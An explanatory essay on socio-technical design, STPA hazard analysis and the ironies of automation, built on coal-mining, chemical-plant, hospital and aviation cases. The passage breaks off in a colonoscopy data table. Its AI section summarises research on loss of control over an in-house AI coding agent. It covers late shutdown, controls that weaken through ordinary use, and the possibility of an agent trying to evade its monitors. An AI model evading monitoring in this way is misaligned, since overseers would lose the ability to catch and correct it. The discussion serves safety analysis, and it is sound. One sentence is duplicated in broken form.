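# Rebuilding Human-Machine Systems After Deployment: Socio-Technical Design as a Response to Automation Risk

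## The claim and where it comes from

Socio-technical design treats people, machines, procedures and organisations as parts of one system and designs them together. It began in British coal mining around 1950 and spread over the next three decades to factories and offices in Europe, North America and India. Applied to automation, it implies that when a machine takes over part of a job and new dangers appear, the people in charge can redesign the jobs, procedures and organisation around the machine to make the system safer, even years after the machine went into use. This gives them an alternative to living with the dangers or removing the machine.

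Suppose the waiters in a restaurant carry paper orders to the kitchen and, while there, mention to the cook any guest who cannot eat nuts. The owner then buys tablets that send orders straight to a kitchen screen. Orders arrive faster, and the waiters stop walking to the kitchen. Because nobody had ever written the allergy warnings down, the tablets have no place for them, and a few weeks later a guest falls ill. The tablets worked as the manufacturer intended and no waiter broke a rule, but the owner had unknowingly removed a conversation that kept guests safe.

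The restaurant is a *socio-technical system*, meaning that its people, machines, procedures and organisation produce a result together and an analyst can study them as one unit. In *Designing Socio-Technical Systems*, McKay, Davis and colleagues (2020) also use a restaurant as their worked example, and contrast their approach with ordinary user-centred design. User-centred design considers people as users of a product, after someone has already decided which functions the product will perform and which the people will.

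*Automation risk* is the risk of harm that arises when machines take over tasks, including harm from how people and machines then interact. (Labour economists use the same words for the loss of jobs, which is a different subject.) A *retrofit* is any change to a human-machine arrangement already in use. Engineers often keep the word for new equipment on old machines, but the socio-technical sense is wider. In the restaurant, the owner could change any of these:

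- the machine: the supplier adds an allergy question that the waiter must answer before the order goes through
- its display: the kitchen screen shows allergy orders in a different colour
- the division of tasks: waiters deliver allergy orders by voice again, and the tablet handles the rest
- procedures: the cook reads the allergy back before starting the dish
- training: new staff learn which dishes contain nuts, and why the old conversation mattered
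- staffing: someone stands at the hatch in busy hours and checks plates against orders
- authority to stop or overrule the machine: any cook may hold an order, whatever the screen shows about waiting times.

The person at the hatch provides *human oversight*, which means monitoring an automated system and intervening in it to reduce risk. Oversight requires both, because someone who can see the wrong plate go past but isn't allowed to stop it doesn't make the guest any safer. The changes also affect one another, and McKay and colleagues warn that changing one part of a work system often has unintended consequences elsewhere. For example, waiters who must answer the allergy question forty times a night may well learn to tap "no" without asking the guest.

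Designers often divide tasks between people and machines early and without much thought. McKay and colleagues describe three ways of doing it. Designers can give each task to whichever does it better, usually permanently. They can automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, a practice whose effects on operators the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made famous. Or they can let tasks pass between people and machines as circumstances change, which at least allows the division to be reconsidered.

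### The coal studies

The idea came out of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, which a group of therapists, researchers and consultants founded in London in 1946. According to Enid Mumford's *The story of socio-technical design* (2006), the founders had developed techniques for helping war-damaged soldiers return to civilian life and believed that the same techniques could improve industrial work.

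Britain had just nationalised its coal mines, and they were doing badly. Eric Trist, a founder of the Tavistock Institute, recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. In 1949 Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported back on how men worked in a seam called the Haighmoor. Elsewhere in the pit, the mechanised "longwall" method required large numbers of men. Managers gave each man a single task and relied on supervisors to coordinate the work. In the Haighmoor, small groups swapped roles and shifts among themselves and needed very little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were few and output was high. The men, not the institute, had proposed this arrangement, with the union's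 support, and had adapted it from the way they worked before mechanisation.

Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, argued that mechanised longwall working had broken up the small self-organising groups on which both safety and productivity depended. The Haighmoor seam provides a good contrast on productivity and morale, but it is weak evidence about safety. Trist's later account of the seam mentions accidents in only two words and gives no counts. The two parts of the pit also differed in roof control. Miners could work the Haighmoor with short faces only because roof control had improved, and that improvement would presumably reduce accidents however the men organised themselves.

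There is better support for the general point that machinery does not determine how the work around it is organised. According to STS Roundtable's *Renewal of the Conceptual Foundation for STS Design (STSD)*, the Tavistock researchers also compared two very different ways of organising work at similar longwall operations. They found that managers had a real choice or, in Trist's words, that "the technological imperative could be disobeyed".

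The group drew its central aim, the *joint optimisation* of the social and technical systems, from the coal studies. For Mumford, this means giving the two equal weight wherever possible. STS Roundtable sets out a stricter version from Trist's colleague Fred Emery. In it, the technical part follows the laws of the physical sciences, the social part follows those of the human sciences and has purposes of its own, and neither can turn an input into an output without the other.

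A manager who picks the best machine first, and then the best staffing for it, can never do better than one who considers machines and staffing together, and will often do worse. McKay and colleagues give the example of coal mining, where machinery took the variety out of the miners' jobs. Motivation fell, absence rose, and the mines then got less out of the machinery. Anyone planning a retrofit is usually in the first manager's position, because the machine is already there.

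### Two of Cherns's principles

Albert Cherns, an associate of the institute, condensed this work into nine principles in *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976). Seven of them come to roughly this:

- The way people design a system should match what they want from it, so a democratic workplace needs a democratic design process.
- The group that meets a deviation should control it, as near as possible to where it starts.
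- Workers should have more skills than an ordinary day requires.
- Boundaries between groups should not block the sharing of knowledge.
- Information should go first to the people who must act on it.
- Rewards and management should support the behaviour that the design relies on.
- Jobs should be reasonably demanding and leave room for learning and decisions.

Mumford puts humane and democratic work first among the movement's aims. Cherns argues more from efficiency and reliability, which makes his list of principles easier to apply to safety. The remaining two principles are the most directly relevant to rebuilding.

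Under *minimal critical specification*, designers must specify what is essential, but no more. They state the result and the limits (McKay and colleagues mention safety and cost) and leave the method to the people who do the work. The restaurant's owner might rule that no plate goes to an allergic guest until someone has checked the ingredients, and let the kitchen decide who checks and how. The principle appeals to anyone who expects to rebuild later, because every detail specified early is one that somebody may have to change. STS Roundtable similarly says that it keeps options open for future job-holders and unforeseen events.

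It is hard to decide what is essential. Before the tablets came, nobody would have listed the waiters' walk to the kitchen as essential. Cherns wrote about design philosophy and left such details open. In dangerous work, the list could also grow very long. An engineer might argue that nearly every step in starting up a reactor is essential, and nobody could refute that from the principle alone. One way to draw up the list is to use STAMP, Nancy Leveson's later theory, which treats accidents as failures to enforce limits on a system's behaviour.

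The principle of *incompletion* holds that design is never finished. The trade magazine Quality Digest quotes Cherns: "Design is a reiterative process. The closure of options opens new ones." He compared it to painting the Forth Bridge, a Scottish railway bridge where, until 2002, painters who reached one end found that the other needed painting again. According to Mumford, people have to keep rethinking structures and objectives because the surroundings keep changing and bringing new demands and conditions. Incompletion is partly a prediction that any arrangement will stop fitting its circumstances and partly advice to keep people working on the redesign.

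People can easily read more into this principle than Cherns intended. The painters never finished, but the bridge was complete and carried trains while they worked. A later conference paper, *Incomplete by design and designing for incompleteness*, finds that designers can use incompleteness productively, and its two cases are Linux and Wikipedia. An editor can reverse a bad change to an encyclopaedia article in moments, but a collision may be the first sign that a braking system is unfinished.

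### Why the movement declined

By the 1970s the approach looked like a success. Norway had written socio-technical criteria for good work into law, Sweden had between 500 and 1,000 work-improvement projects under way by 1973, and Volvo had replaced the moving line at its Kalmar plant with groups that each assembled a whole car. Few of these efforts lasted, as Mumford concedes, and her explanation is mostly economic. Firms had taken up socio-technical projects when labour was scarce and they feared losing staff. Individual senior managers usually started the projects without much support from the rest of the company, and few trade unions joined in, since many saw a threat to their influence. Then a recession began and the labour shortage ended. Companies in the 1980s wanted lower costs and fewer employees. They came to see socio-technical methods as expensive and risky, and many turned to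 lean production, which standardised work that socio-technical designers had wanted groups to decide how to do themselves.

The movement also made a mistake of its own at the start of the 1980s, when the members of its international council resigned to make way for a younger generation and found that they had not prepared one.

A retrofit can work and still not last, and in Mumford's account power is part of the reason. At a cotton mill in Ahmedabad, a group of workers took charge of a group of looms and productivity rose. By 1963 the old methods were back because a new management was reluctant to give up power. In the British mines, the union disliked group working because it interfered with wage bargaining, and the Coal Board did not want trouble with the union.

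Mumford ran socio-technical projects herself from the 1960s on, and a practitioner might prefer an explanation that mostly blames the economy. In the 2011 handbook chapter *Socio-technical Systems*, Baxter finds more fault with the methods. Their users never agreed on exactly what counts as a socio-technical system or on how to judge success, and the methods helped more with analysing existing systems than with building good ones. Both explanations could be true, but Baxter's is more worrying for safety, because people who have not agreed on what success is are unlikely to have measured it.

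### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that people can rebuild a system after deployment comes in three strengths:

- (a) People can alter a human-machine arrangement after it has gone into use.
- (b) Such alterations measurably reduce harm.
- (c) It is therefore acceptable to deploy first and correct later.

A few examples are enough to support (a), and the Ahmedabad mill is one, even though its managers later reversed the change. Supporting (b) takes much more evidence, because researchers must count the harm before and after the change, or with and without it, and check that the change did not create new harm elsewhere. The Tavistock studies mainly examined output, absence and the quality of working life, so they support (b) only indirectly.

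No amount of evidence for (a) or (b) establishes (c). Suppose a machine injures ten people a year, and after five years its operator fits a guard that prevents nine in ten injuries. That would be excellent evidence for (b). But the machine would already have injured fifty people, and the guard's success would not show that those injuries were acceptable. If anything, it would raise the question of why the operator did not fit the guard at the start.

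Whether (c) holds for a given machine depends on whether the harm is reversible, whether the operator will notice the fault in time, whether the people exposed had any say, and whether the correction will actually come, since a machine tends to get harder to change once contracts and habits have formed around it. There is a real case for (c), because some hazards appear only in use, as the restaurant's did, and because delaying a machine that prevents more harm than it causes, even before anyone corrects it, also does harm. Anyone who defends (c) on these grounds needs to estimate both the harm people will suffer before the correction arrives and the harm from holding the machine back.

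## Safety as a property of the whole system

To make a system safer by rebuilding it, designers first have to work out where the danger comes from. Engineers have traditionally traced accidents to a chain of failures, in which a valve sticks or an operator presses the wrong button, one failure leads to another, and somebody gets hurt. Engineers who take this view prevent accidents by making each part more reliable and by adding *barriers*, which are devices or rules that stop a hazard from becoming a loss. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions. For example, a car going too fast for a wet road is in a hazardous state, even if nothing is in its way.

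This works well for parts that wear out, but it helps much less when every part works as intended but the combination is dangerous, as with the restaurant's tablets.

### An explosion in which the safeguards worked

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses the accident using the Dutch Safety Board's report. Operators were restarting the plant after a brief stop to replace the catalyst pellets in the reactor. They warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets, which everyone involved had believed was impossible, and the reaction produced gas and raised the pressure.

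Meanwhile the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level. An automatic protection system then closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as the designers had intended, but it also trapped the gas. The operators went on heating, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. The reactor burst, and the blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite.

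No safeguard broke down before the vessels burst, and a more reliable protection system would still have trapped the gas. The catalyst's composition had changed after scientists first showed it to be harmless with ethylbenzene, and nobody tested it again. If this counts as a failure, it is one of management, and better valve maintenance would not have corrected it.

Leveson chose this accident to make her point, so it can't show how common such accidents are. Radiotherapy provides some wider support. According to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, a task group of American medical physicists reported that errors came more often from workflow than from equipment and software. The sociologist Charles Perrow went further than Leveson and argued that some technologies make such accidents unavoidable.

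### From the operator to the government

The Moerdijk operators were less to blame than their actions suggest. They added heat when the reactor was already too hot because they thought it was warming too slowly, and they did not use the manual trip switches. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. They had no training in starting up the plant, and engineers had configured the control computer for normal running, so it gave them little help. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots, and the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising.

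In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a way to trace the causes of such events beyond the staff directly involved. He arranged everyone who affects a dangerous process in layers, with the staff who work on it at the bottom, then managers, the company, regulators and industry associations, and the government at the top. Laws, regulations, policies and plans pass down through the layers, and reports of what is happening should pass up. People in one layer often can't see how their decisions combine with those in another.

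At Moerdijk there were problems in every layer:

- Staff: operators wrote the start-up instructions themselves, without the experience to do so, and left out the nitrogen flow because everyone thought it unimportant.
- Managers: they assigned people to the start-up who lacked the qualifications listed in the plant's own safety report, and no safety engineer reviewed the instructions.
- Company: the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, yet the hazard analysts at Moerdijk still assumed that it was harmless.
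- Regulators: inspectors mainly checked that the right documents existed, with a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them.
- Government: partly for lack of resources, it relied on companies to find their own shortcomings.

### STAMP

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is Leveson's account of accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints. A *safety constraint* is a limit on the system's behaviour that must hold to avoid a hazard, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor.

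Controllers enforce the constraints. A controller can be a person, a computer program, a manager or a regulator. Each one works inside a *control loop*, which consists of the controller, its actions, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. Each controller has a *process model*, which is its picture of the process's current state, held as a belief by a person or as stored values in software. The controller uses this model to choose its actions, and feedback updates the model.

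Control can break down because a part fails, as in the traditional view, but also because the controller follows a bad rule or the process model no longer matches reality. A mismatch can come from poor training, or from feedback that is wrong, late or missing. The Moerdijk operators made a sensible decision for the reactor they believed they had. Better training in the existing instructions would have taught them the same false belief about the catalyst.

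In Cherns's terms, the safety constraints are the essentials that designers must specify, and the people doing the work can decide the rest.

Engineers usually measure risk by combining the probability of a failure with its severity. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls enforce the constraints. Leveson defines it this way partly because nobody has good statistics on how often new software will do the wrong thing in a new setting. But a STAMP analysis doesn't produce a number, so anyone planning a retrofit can't use it alone to say how much risk a change removes.

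### STPA and an invented infusion pump

In a 2018 handbook, Leveson and John Thomas set out STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. STPA has four steps, and an invented hospital example shows how they work.

An infusion pump pushes a painkiller into a patient's vein at a steady rate. The hospital pharmacy supplies the drug in bags and keeps a list of drug concentrations in the pump's memory. The doctor prescribes 2 milligrams an hour. The nurse enters the dose, and the pump uses the listed concentration to calculate how much liquid to deliver. The usual bags contain 1 milligram per millilitre, so the pump delivers 2 millilitres an hour. Then the pharmacy changes supplier, and the new bags contain 2 milligrams per millilitre. If nobody updates the list, the pump will still deliver 2 millilitres an hour, and the patient will receive 4 milligrams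 an hour, twice the prescribed dose.

**Step 1** is to define the losses and hazards. The losses here are a patient's death or injury, and avoidable pain. The hazards are the drug flowing too fast, and the drug flowing too slowly or not at all. Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, the patient must never receive the drug faster than the doctor prescribed.

The people with a stake in the system decide what counts as a loss, and they sometimes include losses other than injuries. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which examines a radiotherapy treatment, lists four losses, including damage to the department's reputation. It links that loss to all twelve of its hazards, but links harm to the patient from treatment to only some of them.

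The second step is to draw the control structure. The pharmacy controls the pump through the list, and influences the nurse through the bags and their labels. The nurse controls the pump through its buttons, and the pump controls the flow into the patient. The nurse gets feedback from the pump's screen and alarms and from the patient's breathing, and reports problems to the pharmacy. A full drawing would also include the ward's managers, the manufacturer and the regulator. Even this small drawing reveals a gap, because the pump gets no feedback about what is in the bag and relies on a number that somebody in the pharmacy typed in.

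**Step 3: find the unsafe control actions.** Analysts take each action in the drawing and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Way of going wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The nurse does not stop the pump when the patient's breathing slows | Too fast |
| Given wrongly | The nurse starts the pump with a strong bag while the list shows the weak concentration | Too fast |
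| Wrong time or order | The pharmacy sends out the strong bags before it updates the pumps | Too fast |
| Wrong duration | The nurse pauses the pump to change a bag and leaves it paused for an hour | Too slow or not at all |

According to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), a complete entry names the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the context and the hazard. The context is easy to leave out, but it matters here because the nurse should normally start the pump, and doing so is unsafe only with that bag and that list.

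In step 4, analysts build loss scenarios. They work out why a competent person might do each of these things and what change would prevent it.

| Scenario | Change | Possible with the pump in use? |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse has eight patients and doesn't see the breathing slow | More staff, or a breathing monitor that stops the pump | Staff, yes. The monitor may have to wait for a new pump that can accept its signal |
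| Weak and strong bags look the same | A different colour for strong bags, and a rule that the nurse compares the label with the screen | Yes, within days |
| One person orders the bags, another updates the pumps, and they don't talk | A named pharmacist releases a new strength only after confirming that every pump has the new figure | Yes, though someone has to find every pump |
| A paused pump is silent | A reminder tone after two minutes | Probably, through a software update that the manufacturer must first test |

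Most of these changes don't alter the pump's hardware. Real analyses lead to a similar mix of changes. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists interface improvements, timing limits, confirmation steps and procedural safeguards as typical results of an STPA.

 gives interface improvements, timing limits, confirmation steps and procedural safeguards as typical results of an STPA.

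Some of these changes are more effective than others. Leveson, in *Safety-III*, puts eliminating a hazard first, making it rarer second and limiting its effects last. In her hospital example, oxygen and medication tubes with incompatible connectors can't be joined by mistake, whereas a policy about checking tubes only makes the mistake less common. Coloured labels on the painkiller bags would likewise only make a mismatch less common. The pharmacy could instead eliminate the mismatch without changing the pump by buying only one strength, at least until a shortage forced it to buy whatever was available.

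Each change can also create new hazards, so the analysts have to repeat the steps. For example, if the breathing monitor stops the pump every time its sensor slips off, patients will lie in pain and nurses will learn to disconnect the monitor.

Leveson describes a real case similar to the invented one. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never needed to give it in similar cases, but this operation was new to the hospital and required it. Nobody had told her this, and the electronic record did not show whose job it was. Blaming the nurse would have left these problems in place. Investigators applied Leveson's methods only after the third such event.

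### Comparisons with older methods

Does STPA find anything that older methods miss? Two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), are common in industry. In fault tree analysis, analysts start from an accident and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In FMEA, they start from the individual parts or steps, list how each could fail, and score each failure for likelihood, severity and ease of detection.

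Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply all three methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They counted how many different software safety requirements the students found and measured how long the work took. The students found more requirements with STPA but needed more time, and they considered the three methods about equally easy to use. This is a fair test of what beginners can do in a classroom. But a longer list of requirements is not necessarily a better one, and one would expect STPA to do well on software.

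Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, reported a result less favorable to STPA. They tested both methods on a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes, and concluded that the methods gave "similar analysis results". Their FMEA included a version adapted to software, which may have made the results more alike.

The comparison Leveson considers most scientific comes from a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP, a standard study in which specialists look for deviations from the intended conditions, such as "no flow". The team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a particular gas supply when another unit shut down, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Jamal and colleagues (2022) then gave the original design information to an STPA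 team who knew nothing about the fire. This team found the problem with less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and in less than half the time.

That is impressive, but the researchers picked a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so STPA could only match or beat it on that incident. A fairer test would run both methods on a number of new plants and wait to see which incidents each team had anticipated.

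None of these comparisons included accident counts. A hazard analysis lists things that could go wrong and changes that might prevent them, but a hospital can have an excellent analysis and never act on it. To show that fewer patients come to harm, the hospital would have to make the changes and count injuries. Leveson credits a systems approach with much of the fall in aviation accidents, but aircraft, training and air traffic control all changed over the same decades, so we can't tell from the trend how much any one method of analysis contributed.

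### When to design for safety

Leveson wants engineers to build safety in from the start, before a detailed design exists, so her school offers little natural support for retrofitting. Systems now contain so much software that changing a finished one is very likely to introduce new problems, and changing requirements late can make a project fail. People under that pressure would rather not find serious faults. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006, concluded that the people assessing the aircraft's safety had concentrated on showing that it was safe rather than looking for unsafe features. The argument about cost still appears in work on AI. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) gives avoiding expensive retrofitting as a reason to address safety early.

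Cherns thought that design never finishes. Leveson thinks that design done late is usually worse, but the two views are compatible, and her theory gives operations a large role. Every design rests on assumptions, and she observes that most accidents follow a change that makes one of them false. Operators can therefore list the assumptions and keep checking them while the system runs. At Moerdijk, a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have exposed the danger before the restart.

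Analysts can also apply STPA to a finished system, but Leveson warns that they will have fewer options. The pump example suggests that hardware becomes difficult to change, while labels, rules and staffing remain easy to change. By Leveson's ranking, these easier changes are often weaker. A hospital that rebuilds late may therefore do a lot of work and still leave the hazard in place.

### Control or adaptation

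The disagreement with Erik Hollnagel is stronger. Hollnagel is a leading figure in resilience engineering, which studies how people keep a system working in conditions its designers did not foresee. He calls the traditional approach Safety-I and says it aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. His alternative, Safety-II, aims for as many things as possible to go right. He argues that things usually go right because people adjust their work to the circumstances, so safety specialists should study ordinary successful work and support those adjustments.

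Leveson rejects almost all of this. She says that Safety-I is a caricature, because engineers have always tried to prevent accidents before they happen. She also finds "going right" too vague to use, since a chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting the area around it. People can also draw the wrong lesson from success. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw led to a massive overdose. She cites Rasmussen's view that people seeking efficiency drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour and often find it only by crossing it. She agrees that people need to be flexible, but argues that they can correct a problem only if the design gives them accurate information in time.

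Hollnagel presents Safety-II as an addition to Safety-I, so people would still look for hazards. He argues that because accidents are rare, people who study only accidents see a small and unusual sample of the work. They may also know the procedures well without knowing what workers actually do.

Leveson is right about the vagueness and the danger of learning from luck. But she overstates her case when she argues that investigators already know why things normally go right, because somebody trained the people and designed the equipment to behave that way. Nobody designed the conversation between the restaurant's waiters and its cook. Anyone watching an ordinary evening there would have found that safeguard before the owner removed it, while a study of past accidents would have missed it because there hadn't been any.

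A retrofit can also cause harm by correcting a fault that staff have already adapted to. Suppose some nurses notice that the new bags are too strong and start entering 1 milligram an hour instead of 2. While the old figure is still on the list, their patients receive the correct dose. When the pharmacy corrects the list, those patients receive half of what the doctor prescribed. The nurses adapted well and the pharmacy fixed a real fault, but the pharmacy needed to know how the nurses were working before it changed anything.

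### Applications to AI

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA carries over to AI in three cases: a model that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, a program that learns to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps still worked but needed adapting, because AI models can be opaque and their abilities uncertain. They wrote a guideline, PHASE, for adapting them. *RL-STPA*, a 2026 paper on systems that learn by trial and error, similarly says that the steps clearly fit engineered components but that analysts must reinterpret them for trained neural networks.

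Other recent work lists causes and hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help operators identify how people could lose control of a system containing AI. The prompts cover one simple control arrangement in operation, but not systems with several AI agents or systems that modify their own training. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards identified include unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with unresolved errors.

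STPA's difficulty limits who can take part. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers invited participants to help analyse the governance of algorithms. Because the full STPA was so complex, they asked participants only to map the system and did the rest of the analysis themselves. This fits awkwardly with the socio-technical tradition, in which Cherns wanted the people affected by a system to help design it.

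The most detailed of these analyses, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), examines an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. The paper models a generic company from public documents and applies three methods to that model.

One of the three was STECA, a method related to STPA for examining early plans. It found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published safety arrangements. For instance, the documents named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could restrict it. Such a person may exist inside a real company, but outsiders can't tell.

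They used STPA to examine the people who oversee the agent and can shut it down. One unsafe control action was shutting the agent down only after it had done harm. This can happen even when nothing breaks, because the warning may sit in a queue, or the staff may recognise the danger and then wait for the company's decision procedure to finish.

The third method was FRAM, which Hollnagel developed to study how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into an accident. Carlucci and colleagues used it to look for ways in which well-designed controls could weaken through normal use, and described four:

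- Staff relax several controls at once under the same pressure to be productive, so that the controls no longer back each other up.
- The company installs a new model overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard against which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation of a change along with the code, and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

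STPA and FRAM thus complemented each other here. But FRAM has its own limit, because its users assume that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, which would be false of an agent trying to evade its monitors.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that these are candidate hazards. They had no operational data to confirm them, used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and expect that other analysts would draw the system differently. Checking whether the controls are weakening would require records over time that only the developers currently have, such as how long staff take to act on an alert, how much code the agent submits per reviewer, and how many exceptions to its permissions have accumulated.

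## What automation does to the people who supervise it

Several changes to the infusion pump relied on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. For example, a nurse had to compare the label on every bag with the pump's screen, although the two would match nearly every time. People do this kind of work badly even when they try hard, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine gets more reliable. Any retrofit that leaves a person in charge of a machine has to deal with this problem.

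### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mostly about industrial plants, begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable, automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. The leftover tasks may have nothing in common, and the designers may have given little thought to how anyone would do them.

The operator also gets two new tasks, watching the machine and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it goes wrong.

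Bainbridge cited work by the psychologist Norman Mackworth as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

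Taking over is harder still. A practised operator can move a process to a new temperature with a few adjustments, and the temperature settles quickly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots the other way. The skill lies in the timing and size of each adjustment, and it fades without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching may be a beginner again. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people build and keep it by using it. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

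Emergencies make these problems worse. People take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill and fewer distractions than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Strauch's 2017 review, which borrows Bainbridge's title *Ironies of Automation*, describes a cruise-ship accident that closely fits her account of operators taking over from automation. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic steering system, and the ship began to wander. When alarms warned them that the ship had reached its turning limit, they raised the limit. They then handed over to the second mate, who knew none of this, and left the bridge. As the turns grew, he switched the automation off and steered by hand, as operators learn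 to do in unfamiliar situations. His corrections made the turns larger still, until the ship leaned 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

Bainbridge explained why such things happen but gave no accident counts to show how often. Later researchers have separated several mechanisms within her argument, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Falling vigilance

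*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something rare. Mackworth's half hour is the usual figure for how long it lasts, but it comes from tasks in which people had little else to do. Pilots and nurses have much else to look at, so the figure is better read as a warning than as a time limit for real jobs. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on drivers' workload and glances away from the road as mixed.

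Strauch's main example is a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet, late in a long flight from Taipei. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft off course, and the autopilot steered harder and harder against the pull until it reached its limit and disconnected. The aircraft went into a spiral dive and came within seconds of hitting the sea before the pilots recovered it. Investigators blamed the captain for not monitoring his instruments, and Strauch treats the accident as a case of people watching automation for too long.

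Fatigue was only part of the problem. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course, so the most obvious sign of trouble did not appear until the autopilot could correct no further. A rested captain would have had a better chance of noticing the fault, but a warning when the autopilot was halfway to its limit would also have improved a tired captain's chances.

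### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency* means checking a machine less because it has worked well. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. Complacent supervisors don't look at the evidence, whereas biased ones may look at it and still follow the machine.

Two landing accidents illustrate complacency. Both involved an autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a speed that the pilots choose. In 1984 a DC-10 approached New York with its autothrottle set to 155 knots, but the autothrottle malfunctioned, and the aircraft flew 30 knots faster and ran off the end of the runway. The pilots relied on the autothrottle even though it had malfunctioned several times recently. In 2009 a Boeing 737 approached Amsterdam with its autothrottle set to 144 knots. The autothrottle malfunctioned,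 and the speed fell to 107 knots, too slow to stay in the air. Nine people died. Both cockpits displayed the true speed, but the pilots noticed it too late.

We can't estimate how common complacency is from accidents, because nobody counts the flights on which the pilots noticed the problem. Experiments can measure it, at least in principle. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) cites two from medicine. In one, doctors examining the bowel moved their eyes less when AI was marking suspicious growths for them. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected cancer less well merely because they expected help from a computer, which should worry anyone who plans to add human reviewers to an algorithm's decisions.

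### Confusion about modes

Many machines have several *modes*, and the same control does different things in different modes. People become confused when the machine changes mode without their noticing.

In 2013 the pilots of a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco set a speed of 132 knots and believed the autothrottle was holding it. But one of them had reduced the engine power by hand, which switched the autothrottle to a mode that no longer controlled speed. The change made no sound and showed only as a small indicator on the display. The aircraft struck the edge of the runway about 20 knots too slow, and three people died.

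The outcome resembles the Amsterdam crash, but here the autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it, so a more reliable one would have done the same thing. Boeing had not told airlines that the autothrottle could stop controlling speed in these circumstances, and the airline's managers and instructors didn't know. More careful pilots would have caught the falling speed, but they could not have learned about a mode unknown to their instructors just by being careful. This is one well-investigated accident, so it explains how the confusion arises but not how often it happens.

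### Deskilling

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI systems that mark suspicious growths on the screen raise this rate by about 8 percentage points on average, according to a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials.

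Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres installed such a system at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

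| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
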